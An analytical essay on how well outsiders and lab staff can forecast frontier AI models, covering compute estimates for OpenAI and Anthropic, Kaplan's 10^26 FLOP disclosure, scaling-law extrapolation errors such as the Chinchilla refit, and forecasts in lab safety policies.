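Outsiders can estimate the size of next year's clusters from what is already under construction. Epoch AI lists a planned site only once building has begun, which in practice lets it see two to three years ahead. It expects Colossus 2 to reach 1,531 MW in 2027. For 2028, it expects New Carlisle to reach 1,925 MW and Microsoft's Wisconsin site to reach 2,263 MW. Plans can change, as when Microsoft paused the second phase of the Wisconsin site in January 2025. Staff probably hear about such delays first,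 though outsiders can also see a halted building site in satellite images.

### From buildings to companies

OpenAI and Anthropic rent most of their computing power, so a forecaster would learn little about their totals by adding up the data centers they own. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) estimates each company's total from other evidence and expresses it as the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would give the same performance.

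OpenAI disclosed that its capacity grew from 200 MW at the end of 2023 to 600 MW a year later and about 1,900 MW at the end of 2025. Epoch AI converts the last figure to 1.74 million H100s, with a 90% interval from 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate estimate based on OpenAI's reported cloud spending gives 1.64 million. The two estimates for the end of 2024 were further apart, at 384,000 and 506,000.

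Anthropic's computing capacity is harder to measure. The main evidence for 2025 is a leaked memo in which OpenAI told its investors that Anthropic had about 1,400 MW, roughly three-quarters of OpenAI's own capacity. OpenAI had reasons to play down a competitor's capacity, but Anthropic reportedly spent only 42% as much as OpenAI on cloud computing that year. Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic's chips may have been cheaper, or that much of its capacity arrived late in the year. It concludes that Anthropic had the equivalent of more than a million H100s.

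Josh You's *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* reports that Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on compute and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. OpenAI's spending has been growing about threefold a year. Other companies' filings can also reveal agreements that photographs of the sites could not show. SpaceX's prospectus, for example, disclosed that Anthropic had agreed in May 2026 to rent capacity at xAI's Colossus sites.

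Chip sales provide a rough check on these totals. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at 2.6-fold in a year. A laboratory can expand its own capacity faster than that only by taking a larger share of the supply. Laboratories still had room to do this at the end of 2025, when OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's AI compute and the five best-equipped laboratories together probably used less than half, according to Epoch AI. As their share rises, chip production will limit their growth more tightly, and outsiders will be able to forecast that growth more easily.

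### What a company does with its chips

These estimates describe capacity. To forecast a particular model, an outsider would also need to know several things that companies usually keep private:

- how many chips will work on the main training run, for how long and how efficiently
- how many will run experiments or generate training data
- how many will serve customers
- when the company will move chips from one job to another

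Contracts between laboratories and cloud providers are often secret, so outsiders may not know which company uses which part of a site.

Anthropic released a little of this information in September 2026, in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*. From 13 to 20 July, safety work took about 6% of the compute that Anthropic used for AI research and development, and research driven by AI took about 12% (EconoTimes, *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July*, 2026). Anthropic argues that compute is among the easiest inputs for outsiders to verify (Wheatley, *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*, 2026).

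The July figures are not much use for forecasting the next model. They cover one week, are shares of an undisclosed total, and don't separate the main training runs from experiments, or research from serving customers. The 6% is also an incomplete measure of safety work, because safety research often needs much less computing power than training a frontier model, as IT之家's *Anthropic：Claude已主导26%内部AI研发工作* (2026) points out.

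### Kaplan's figures for Claude

A more useful disclosure came on 4 December 2026, in the article that also contained Anthropic's loss curve. Kaplan wrote that Anthropic had trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with less than 10²⁶ FLOP, including some that advanced the frontier, and that public estimates had typically been too high. His colleague Sam McCandlish added that many of the models had used considerably less. *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) notes that McCandlish also confirmed that the figure includes reinforcement learning.

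A training run of 10²⁶ operations is surprisingly small for a company with so many chips. Suppose that all the chips at New Carlisle were Trainium2, an Amazon design, and ran at 30% of their theoretical peak. By Epoch AI's figures for the site's power and the chips' performance, New Carlisle could perform about 4 × 10²⁷ operations in 100 days, or 10²⁶ in two and a half days. The site was smaller when Anthropic trained the earlier 2026 models, but even at the end of 2025 it could have performed 10²⁶ operations in about four days. An outsider who knew the exact size of the cluster and assumed that most of it went to one long run would have overestimated the model's compute many times over.

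The word "most" in Kaplan's statement leaves room for exceptions. Commenting on backslashN's post, Vladimir Nesov pointed out that Mythos and Fable could still have used more than 10²⁶ FLOP, and guessed that the smaller runs included Claude Opus 4.5 to 4.8. If so, Kaplan's figure may not cover the models that outsiders most wanted to forecast.

According to 机器之心's report on the article, Kaplan also thinks algorithmic progress has been the main source of recent gains in capability, so a model's total training compute is a much worse guide to its strength than its pretraining loss. He thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any training run above 10²⁶ FLOP, even if it did nothing to slow its research. He still calls compute perhaps the most important resource for AI research, because experiments, synthetic data and RL all need it.

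The 10²⁶ figure matters partly because laws in California and New York use it to define frontier models. Anthropic has argued since June for a threshold of 10²⁵. According to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, though he concedes that he can't see their data. He also acknowledged that disclosing the figure put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage. Ritchie (2026) argues in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that other companies could publish their figures immediately, since each already knows how much compute it used for every model.

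### How much exact knowledge of compute would help

A model's strength depends on its training compute and its training recipe's algorithmic efficiency, meaning how little compute the recipe needs to reach a given performance level. Effective compute is training compute multiplied by the gain in efficiency since some reference date. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025) estimated that efficiency improves about sixfold a year. At that rate, a model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would match one trained a year earlier with 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP.

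Suppose an outsider can predict next year's training compute within a factor of 1.5 and next year's efficiency within a factor of 3, with the same confidence in both ranges. If the two errors are independent, they combine like this:

total factor = e^√((ln 1.5)² + (ln 3)²) = e^√(0.16 + 1.21) ≈ 3.2

An insider who knew the compute exactly but was as unsure about efficiency as an outsider would still be uncertain by a factor of 3.0. Knowing the compute helps very little because the larger error dominates once both are squared. If algorithmic progress is sixfold a year, a factor of 3 equals about seven months of progress, and a factor of 1.5 equals less than three months.

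The result reverses when compute is the more uncertain of the two:

| Uncertainty in compute | Uncertainty in efficiency | Total | Total if compute is known exactly | Total if efficiency is known exactly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 | 3 | 3.2 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3 | 3 | 4.7 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 4 | 1.5 | 4.2 | 1.5 | 4.0 |

A factor of 1.5 is reasonable for a company's total capacity, since Epoch AI's ranges for OpenAI and Anthropic are about that wide. It's optimistic for a single training run, as Kaplan's disclosure shows. The last row is more realistic when a company keeps roughly the same recipe but makes one run much larger. For example, most of the error in McAleese's GPT-4 forecast may have come from his low compute estimate.

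In *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, Todd noticed that Claude Mythos Preview cost about five times as much to use as earlier models, which suggested that it was about five times larger. Outsiders could infer this only after Anthropic announced the price, months after its staff knew the model's size. But price is weak evidence of size, and a model five times larger doesn't necessarily use five times the compute.

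The assumption of independent errors also fails when outsiders infer efficiency from a model's known performance. If a forecaster thinks a model used 3 × 10²⁶ FLOP when it used 10²⁶, the forecaster will also underestimate its efficiency by a factor of 3. The two errors cancel, so the estimate of effective compute is right, and a forecast that simply extends the growth in effective compute is unaffected. But a forecast will be wrong if the forecaster expects compute and efficiency to grow at different rates from before, for example because chips are running short, and has misjudged how much each contributed to past growth.

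Staff also have better information about efficiency, because their small training runs measure it directly. This information is probably more useful to them than knowing about the chip orders, at least when the next run is an ordinary step up in size.

### What compute predicts from public data

Outsiders have tested how far public compute figures predict benchmark scores. Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto did so in *Observational Scaling Laws* (2024), using about 100 public models instead of training their own. They condensed each model's benchmark results into a few underlying measures of capability. Within a family of models that share a recipe, each measure followed a simple line:

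capability = θ · log(C) + ν

C is training compute. The constants θ and ν differ between model families because some training recipes convert compute into capability more efficiently. Anyone who knew a family's constants could predict how a larger model in it would perform. But a new recipe has new constants, so knowing its compute isn't enough to predict its performance. The researchers could also predict GPT-4's performance on agent tasks from its scores on simpler tests, without OpenAI's secret compute figure.

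In *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026) estimated the best score that developers could realistically reach with a given amount of pretraining compute. This suits models trained with different recipes better than predicting an average score does. They set the limit at the score that 98% of models with that much compute do not exceed, so that a few outliers would not determine it. They fitted an S-shaped curve to the limit on each of six benchmarks, using about 5,000 existing results and 2,000 new ones. At 10²⁴ FLOP, the limit was 83% on IFEval, which tests instruction following; 54% on the hardest level of the MATH contest problems; and 42% on the science test GPQA.

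Zhang and colleagues tested whether the limits moved by fitting the curves to models from one period and checking them against models from the next. If a limit hasn't moved, about 2% of the newer models should beat it. On four of the six benchmarks, covering general reasoning and knowledge, the share was within two percentage points of that. Too many newer models beat the old limit on the mathematics test and, to a lesser extent, on IFEval. Pretrained models also fell furthest below the limit on these two tests, so training after pretraining had more room to raise scores.

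The stable limits are only partly useful to forecasters because Zhang and colleagues checked each curve only at levels of compute that both periods had in common. The test therefore doesn't show whether the curves hold for larger models than anyone has trained. Accounting for compute also reduced prediction error on newer models by only about a fifth, compared with using a single fixed limit for each benchmark. The periods in that test ended in March 2025, when few open developers had reasoning models.

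The moving limit in mathematics is probably the better precedent for a frontier laboratory, because RL has concentrated on problems whose answers a program can check. On such tasks, a forecaster who knew the next run's compute would also need to predict how far the limit will have risen by then.

### Compute for experiments

The calculations so far may undervalue knowledge of compute, because better algorithms don't appear by themselves. Researchers find them by running experiments, and experiments need chips. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, makes this argument with a formula from Ryan Greenblatt, in which the rate of software progress is proportional to

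(research labour)^0.55 × (R&D compute)^0.45

If AI makes researchers twice as productive and the number of chips stays the same, progress speeds up by a factor of 2^0.55, or about 1.46. To double the rate of progress, Anthropic would also have to double its R&D compute. Tadepalli argues that it had a strong incentive to do so, because having twice as many ideas is of little use without more chips to test them on.

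METR attributed 80% of Anthropic's acceleration to AI. Under Tadepalli's assumptions, that 80% should be split 55 to 45 between AI and the extra compute, so AI accounts for 44% of the acceleration and compute for 36%. METR's finding that faster growth in training compute didn't cause the acceleration doesn't rebut this, because compute for experiments is separate from training compute.

The argument has some support from inside Anthropic. According to Barlark's *Anthropic's Acceleration Had a GPU Budget* (2026), an AI-written summary of the debate, one researcher told METR that staff were now limited by "ideas & compute" rather than by writing code. However, METR expected no significant shortage of compute for experiments over the next 12 months. Tadepalli replies that there is no shortage precisely because Anthropic can keep adding chips.

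Anthropic hasn't published the increase in its R&D compute, so Tadepalli infers it from the company's incentives, which is the weak point of the calculation. The calculation also assumes that each additional chip costs the same, although a company may have to take chips away from paying customers. Anthropic's total spending on compute has grown about fourfold a year since 2023, but this growth was already under way before progress sped up, so it can't explain the speedup.

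If Tadepalli is broadly right, an error about compute affects a forecast twice. Suppose that next year Anthropic has 1.5 times as much compute as an outsider expects, both for experiments and for its main training run. By Greenblatt's formula, algorithmic progress would be 1.2 times as fast, so efficiency would improve about 8.6-fold instead of sixfold, or 1.4 times as much as expected. With the larger training run, effective compute would be about 2.1 times the forecast. If the overall uncertainty about efficiency is unchanged, knowing the compute exactly would narrow the uncertainty about effective compute from a factor of 3.6 to 2.8, instead of from 3.2 to 3.0.

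That is a worthwhile improvement, but it depends on knowing how much compute will go to experiments, which satellite images don't show. A company can double its compute for experiments without a new building by moving chips away from serving customers.

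## How many model generations ahead the forecasts reach

A forecaster who knows next year's compute still has to guess which recipe engineers will use, and the guess gets harder the further in the future the model is. Scaling laws often cover an enormous range of compute, which can obscure this difficulty. OpenAI forecast GPT-4's loss from models with at most 1/10,000 of its compute, nominally the same gap in compute as between GPT-2 and GPT-4. But OpenAI had already started training GPT-4 when it made the forecast, so it didn't have to guess the recipe.

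### Distance in compute and distance in time

The extrapolation ratio measures how far a forecast reaches in compute, but not how many months or model generations separate the forecast from the finished model. A forecast can cover a lot of compute and very little time because the small models share the large model's recipe. OpenAI's engineers could train small versions of GPT-4, but not of a model two generations later, because nobody had worked out how to build that model.

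If a company's largest training run grew fourfold a year, it would take 6.6 years to grow 10,000-fold. At the sixfold annual improvement that Ho and colleagues estimated, algorithmic efficiency would rise about 150,000-fold over the same period, more than the growth in compute. A scaling law for today's training recipe would leave out all of that gain.

The length of a generation also varies. GPT-4 came out almost three years after GPT-3, whereas gw inferred that GPT-6.2 followed OpenAI's previous large pretraining run by five or six months. Two generations take nearly six years at the first pace and about one year at the second.

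### How two good fits drift apart

Even with a fixed recipe, errors grow with distance in compute. Here are two invented scaling laws with different floors and exponents:

Curve A: L = 0.5 + 1.5 · C^(−0.06)

Curve B: L = 1 + C^(−0.098)

An engineer has trained small models with compute from 1 to 100, in units of the smallest run, and wants to extend the trend.

| Compute | Curve A | Curve B | Extra compute needed on curve B to reach curve A's loss |
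|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.000 | 2.000 | – |
| 10 | 1.806 | 1.798 | – |
| 100 | 1.638 | 1.637 | – |
| 1,000 | 1.491 | 1.508 | 1.4 times |
| 10,000 | 1.363 | 1.406 | 3.1 times |
| 1,000,000 | 1.155 | 1.258 | about 185 times |

Between 1 and 100, the curves never differ by more than 0.009, and slightly imperfect tuning could easily change a small model's loss by that much. One order of magnitude beyond the data, they differ by about 0.02, which hardly matters. Four orders of magnitude beyond it, they differ by 0.10. If curve B is correct, the company would need about 185 times the planned compute to get the loss that curve A predicts. If algorithmic efficiency improves sixfold a year, making up that difference would take almost three years.

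Lourie and colleagues saw the same problem with real models in 2026. They fitted several scaling laws, each to a separate sample of 128 runs at four sizes from 4 million to 34 million parameters. The curves agreed near the data, but their estimated floors varied greatly. Long-range comparisons of two scaling laws therefore depend mostly on two unreliable estimates of the floor.

DeepMind's Chinchilla paper is a well-known example of a fit that looked much more certain than it was. Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues (2024), in *Chinchilla Scaling*, tried to repeat one of its three methods. They didn't have DeepMind's data, so they recovered the results of 245 training runs from the positions and colours of dots in a published chart. After dropping five outliers, they got a noticeably different formula:

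DeepMind: L = 1.69 + 406/N^0.339 + 411/D^0.285

Besiroglu and colleagues: L = 1.82 + 482/N^0.348 + 2,085/D^0.366

For a model with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both formulas give a loss of 2.53. For Chinchilla itself, they give 1.92 and 1.97. For a model with the compute Epoch AI estimated for GPT-4 and Chinchilla's balance of size and data, they give 1.82 and 1.90.

Part of this difference arose because DeepMind's team averaged the errors over all the runs instead of summing them, which made its software stop searching before it found the best constants. The same mistake made the result look more precise than it was. When the team refitted the formula to random resamples of its data to measure uncertainty, the constants barely moved from their starting values. It reported that the best model size grows as compute raised to a power between 0.454 and 0.455. Besiroglu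 and colleagues calculated that this interval should be about 50 times wider, and that one as narrow as DeepMind's would need about 600,000 training runs, when DeepMind had probably done fewer than 500. One of DeepMind's lead authors later confirmed the cause.

*Automated High-Precision Extraction and Forensic Verification of Data-Bearing Vector Figures* (2026) repeated the check from the same chart and also found an interval more than 40 times too narrow. Neither check overturned DeepMind's main advice to increase model size and data equally. The corrected formula supports that advice better than the faulty one did, giving about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio DeepMind used for Chinchilla, instead of about 70.

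Even a correct fit leaves a lot of uncertainty. The standard error of the new floor is 0.03, so even with data from 240 training runs, the 95% interval runs from roughly 1.76 to 1.88. *Bayesian Neural Scaling Law Extrapolation with Prior-Data Fitted Networks* (2025) points out that most forecasters fit a single best curve. Anyone using a scaling law to plan a much larger run should want to see the range of curves that fit the data about equally well.

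### Curves that bend

All these fits assume that the trend keeps its shape. Caballero, Gupta and colleagues (2022), in *Broken Neural Scaling Laws*, proposed a formula for trends that change direction. With one bend, it is

y = a + b · x^(−c₀) · (1 + (x/d)^(1/f))^(−c₁f)

Here y is the error or loss, and x is compute, model size or the amount of data. The curve bends at x = d. Well below d, the last bracket is close to 1, leaving an ordinary power law with a floor of a and an exponent of c₀. Well above d, the exponent becomes c₀ + c₁. f sets how gradual the bend is, and each further bend adds three constants.

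In a public set of scaling results, this formula extrapolated better than four simpler ones on 69% of the image tasks and 75% of the language tasks. In one test, it accurately predicted results at more than 100,000 times the largest scale used to fit it.

Sharp bends in a scaling curve are harder to forecast. The researchers trained small transformers to add four-digit numbers, using training sets of different sizes. The error started falling much faster at about 415 examples, but they could extrapolate the rest of the curve only if they included results from training sets of at least 720. Even when they simulated the same curve without random noise, as if they had repeated every experiment infinitely many times, they still needed data from right up to the bend.

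Caballero and colleagues conclude that no existing method can extrapolate past a sharp bend that lies well beyond the data. Running more small models reduces noise, but it doesn't help predict the bend if their results show no sign of it. The successful long extrapolation doesn't contradict this, since there was evidently no such bend in the range it covered. But a forecaster can't tell from how well the curve fits whether a bend lies ahead.

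### Whether small runs can pick the right recipe

A laboratory often only has to choose between two designs for a large model, which should be easier than predicting the model's exact loss. Lourie and colleagues tested this on where to put a transformer's normalisation layers, a question that had taken the field nearly three years to settle. These layers rescale the numbers passing through the network to keep them in a manageable range. The original design put the layers after each main step of the calculation (post-norm), but most developers now put them before it (pre-norm).

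The researchers trained both designs at 4 million, 34 million and 134 million parameters, with at least 128 combinations of settings for each design and size. By their figures, the whole experiment used about as much compute as five runs at 1 billion parameters. They fitted scaling laws to the two smaller sizes and checked them on the largest.

Pre-norm did better at the sizes the researchers tested. For larger sizes, the curves predicted that post-norm would eventually overtake it if each design had its own floor, but that pre-norm would stay ahead if both had the same floor.

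They chose pre-norm anyway, partly because it was ahead at scales near the data, where the curves are most reliable. They had also found post-norm harder to tune at every stage, and this improved only slightly as the models grew. Results from larger models support their choice. *LayerRoPE* (2026) compared several designs at up to 1 billion parameters and found that post-norm failed to scale. At 500 million parameters, training collapsed at all but the lowest learning rates, and at 1 billion the model did not converge well. The difficulty of tuning was the important clue, and it doesn't appear in an extrapolated loss curve.

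This is encouraging, but Lourie and colleagues already knew which design the field preferred. Someone without that knowledge might have trusted the curve with separate floors. They also limit their method to choices about the model itself. When the training data changes, equal losses no longer imply equal abilities, so they doubt that small runs can settle questions about data. They may be too pessimistic, since Patel, Reddy and colleagues used tiny models to pick the better of two datasets more than 85% of the time, although the larger models in that test had only 1 billion parameters.

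Small runs can also compare only recipes that someone has already proposed. This limitation has little effect on forecasts for the next model but much more on forecasts for the one after that.

### Forecasts in safety policies

Companies' safety policies depend on some forecasts before anyone can check them. The first policies needed only short forecasts. Anthropic's 2023 policy called for new tests of dangerous capabilities after every fourfold increase in effective compute. OpenAI's first framework, also from 2023, called for them after every doubling, and in 2024 Google DeepMind aimed to test after every sixfold increase. These rules assume that a model won't become dangerous between tests. If efficiency alone improved sixfold a year, a fourfold increase in effective compute would take about nine months, and growth in compute would shorten that.

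Forecasts in later documents reached further ahead. According to METR's *Review of the Anthropic Summer 2025 Pilot Sabotage Risk Report* (2025), Anthropic argued that its finding of very low sabotage risk from Claude Opus 4 and 4.1 also applied to future models within a stated scope. In May 2026, METR (2026) judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion about automated research, partly because the argument overlooked the possibility of substantial acceleration before research was fully automated.

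Anthropic's current policy explicitly allows the company to act on a forecast, because an expected doubling in the pace of progress can meet its threshold for AI-accelerated progress. Zinner (2026) points out in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that the trend must also seem likely to lead to even greater acceleration if it continues, so Anthropic needs a forecast even when the doubling has already happened.

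Expectations are worth counting because benchmark scores arrive after the research that produced them, and a change of pace takes time to show. If progress doubled from 13.6 points a year on Anthropic's index, the new trend would be only 3.4 points above the old one after three months. That gap is smaller than the uncertainty in Claude Opus 5's score, whose interval extended more than four points on either side.

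Anthropic amended its securities filing twice in about two weeks:

| Date in 2026 | What Anthropic told investors |
|---|---|
| 26 October | It might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards |
| 2 November | It had already failed to notice one in time, and might imminently meet the threshold |
| 10 November | It had met the threshold, based on its overall pace and what it expected from future models |

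The admission of 2 November is some of the best evidence on how far ahead insiders can forecast. Anthropic had the internal scores, the small training runs and the researchers, and still recognised an acceleration only after it had happened.

Anthropic disclosed very little evidence for its determination. The filing doesn't name the future models or state how much acceleration Anthropic expects from them, or when. METR saw forecasts of future models' metrics but could not share them, because Anthropic redacted them to avoid helping competitors. The system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, dated a day before the filing, says that Anthropic was uncertain but did not think the model had met the threshold. This is compatible with the filing, which covers the company's expected progress rather than that one model.

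The November statement is weak evidence that Anthropic can forecast several generations ahead, because the forecast may only have needed to reach the next model. In August, Anthropic said publicly that AI was speeding up its progress by less than a factor of two. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) reports that Anthropic was less confident in the private version of the document. Its central estimate was just below two, and it thought this was more likely too high than too low, but it considered it plausible that the true figure was above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one set of private figures. With a speed-up that close to two, Anthropic could expect to cross the threshold with its next model.

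Anthropic's forecast is also hard to prove wrong, because it gives neither a figure nor a date. Pachocki predicted a specific loss, though not the abilities that would come with it. Under the policy, Anthropic's decision still calls for steps such as recording critical development work and using AI to search the records for suspicious behaviour by people or models.

### One generation ahead

The case for forecasting the next model's loss is strong because engineers have usually settled most of the training recipe and can include a run large enough to keep the extrapolation short. In the two-curve example, a final test run with a hundredth of the planned compute would limit the disagreement between the curves to about 0.04. A serious miss would more likely come from a fault in the large run or a sharp bend in the loss trend than from that disagreement.

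The next model's abilities are harder to forecast, but staff have good information about them. Any method that will greatly improve that model has probably already worked in small tests, as OpenAI's reasoning method had by November 2023. Those tests may not show how large the gain will be, and the public RL curves predict only the later part of a run that has already started. Even so, staff can expect a break in the trend when outsiders have no particular reason to.

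### Two generations ahead

For the model after next, staff have to forecast the training recipe as well as its results. They know which ideas look promising, but OpenAI's experience before o1 suggests that many of those will fail. Compute plans are less helpful for this forecast because better algorithms may improve the model more than extra chips.

The uncertainty depends on whether errors cancel. Suppose that a forecaster can predict how much each new recipe will improve efficiency to within a factor of 2. The table converts the combined error into months of progress at a sixfold improvement a year:

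| Generations ahead | If each error is independent | If every error is in the same direction |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Factor of 2 (5 months) | Factor of 2 (5 months) |
| 2 | Factor of 2.7 (7 months) | Factor of 4 (9 months) |
| 3 | Factor of 3.3 (8 months) | Factor of 8 (14 months) |

Forecast errors are more likely to be independent when progress comes from many unrelated ideas, some better than expected and some worse. If something changes the pace of all research at once, the errors will tend to be in the same direction. AI assistance could do that, and METR thinks it accounts for most of Anthropic's current acceleration. A forecast two generations ahead is therefore useful for rough planning, but not for deciding which safeguards a particular model will need. Staff probably still have some advantage two generations ahead, mainly because they may notice a change of pace a few months early.

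### Three or more generations ahead

Nobody has small-scale results for a recipe three generations away. Some forecasters argue that steady trends are more useful at this distance than knowledge of any one method, because when one method stops giving large gains, researchers find another. There is decent evidence for this. METR found in 2025 that the length of software tasks the best models could complete had doubled about every seven months from 2019 to 2024, a period that spans GPT-2 and the first reasoning models. In 2026, Epoch AI's index kept rising at about the same rate even though OpenAI's pretraining loss began to fall much faster.

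Extrapolating a trend fails when the pace of progress changes, and it has changed at least once since 2024. By September 2025, a forecast based on the trend from before reasoning models would have been 12.5 points too low on Epoch AI's index. People also tend to remember the trends that stayed straight, which makes extrapolation look more reliable than it is. Forecasters also can't tell from a trend in an overall score which new abilities are behind it, and those are often what a safety team most needs to know.

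Long forecasts also depend heavily on how the forecaster models the trend. *AI Futures Timelines and Takeoff Model* (2025) argues that extrapolating trends and modelling what drives them leaves people better prepared. It also reports that improvements to the model had moved its authors' forecast by roughly three to five years since they published the scenario *AI 2027* in April 2025. Most new benchmark results would justify a much smaller change.

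METR's evidence of acceleration can support very different forecasts, depending on whether the acceleration continues. Cotra writes that if it compounds, a naive extrapolation implies superintelligence within a year. Mowshowitz thinks AI could be fully improving itself in less than a year, and puts current progress several months ahead of *AI 2027*. Lorica notes that METR found no obvious bottleneck to further acceleration over the next year, but this doesn't show that acceleration will continue. At a steady 29 points a year, Anthropic's index would rise by 58 points in two years. If the pace doubled after the first year, it would rise by 87. Both forecasts fit the current scores, and small training runs can't show which is right.
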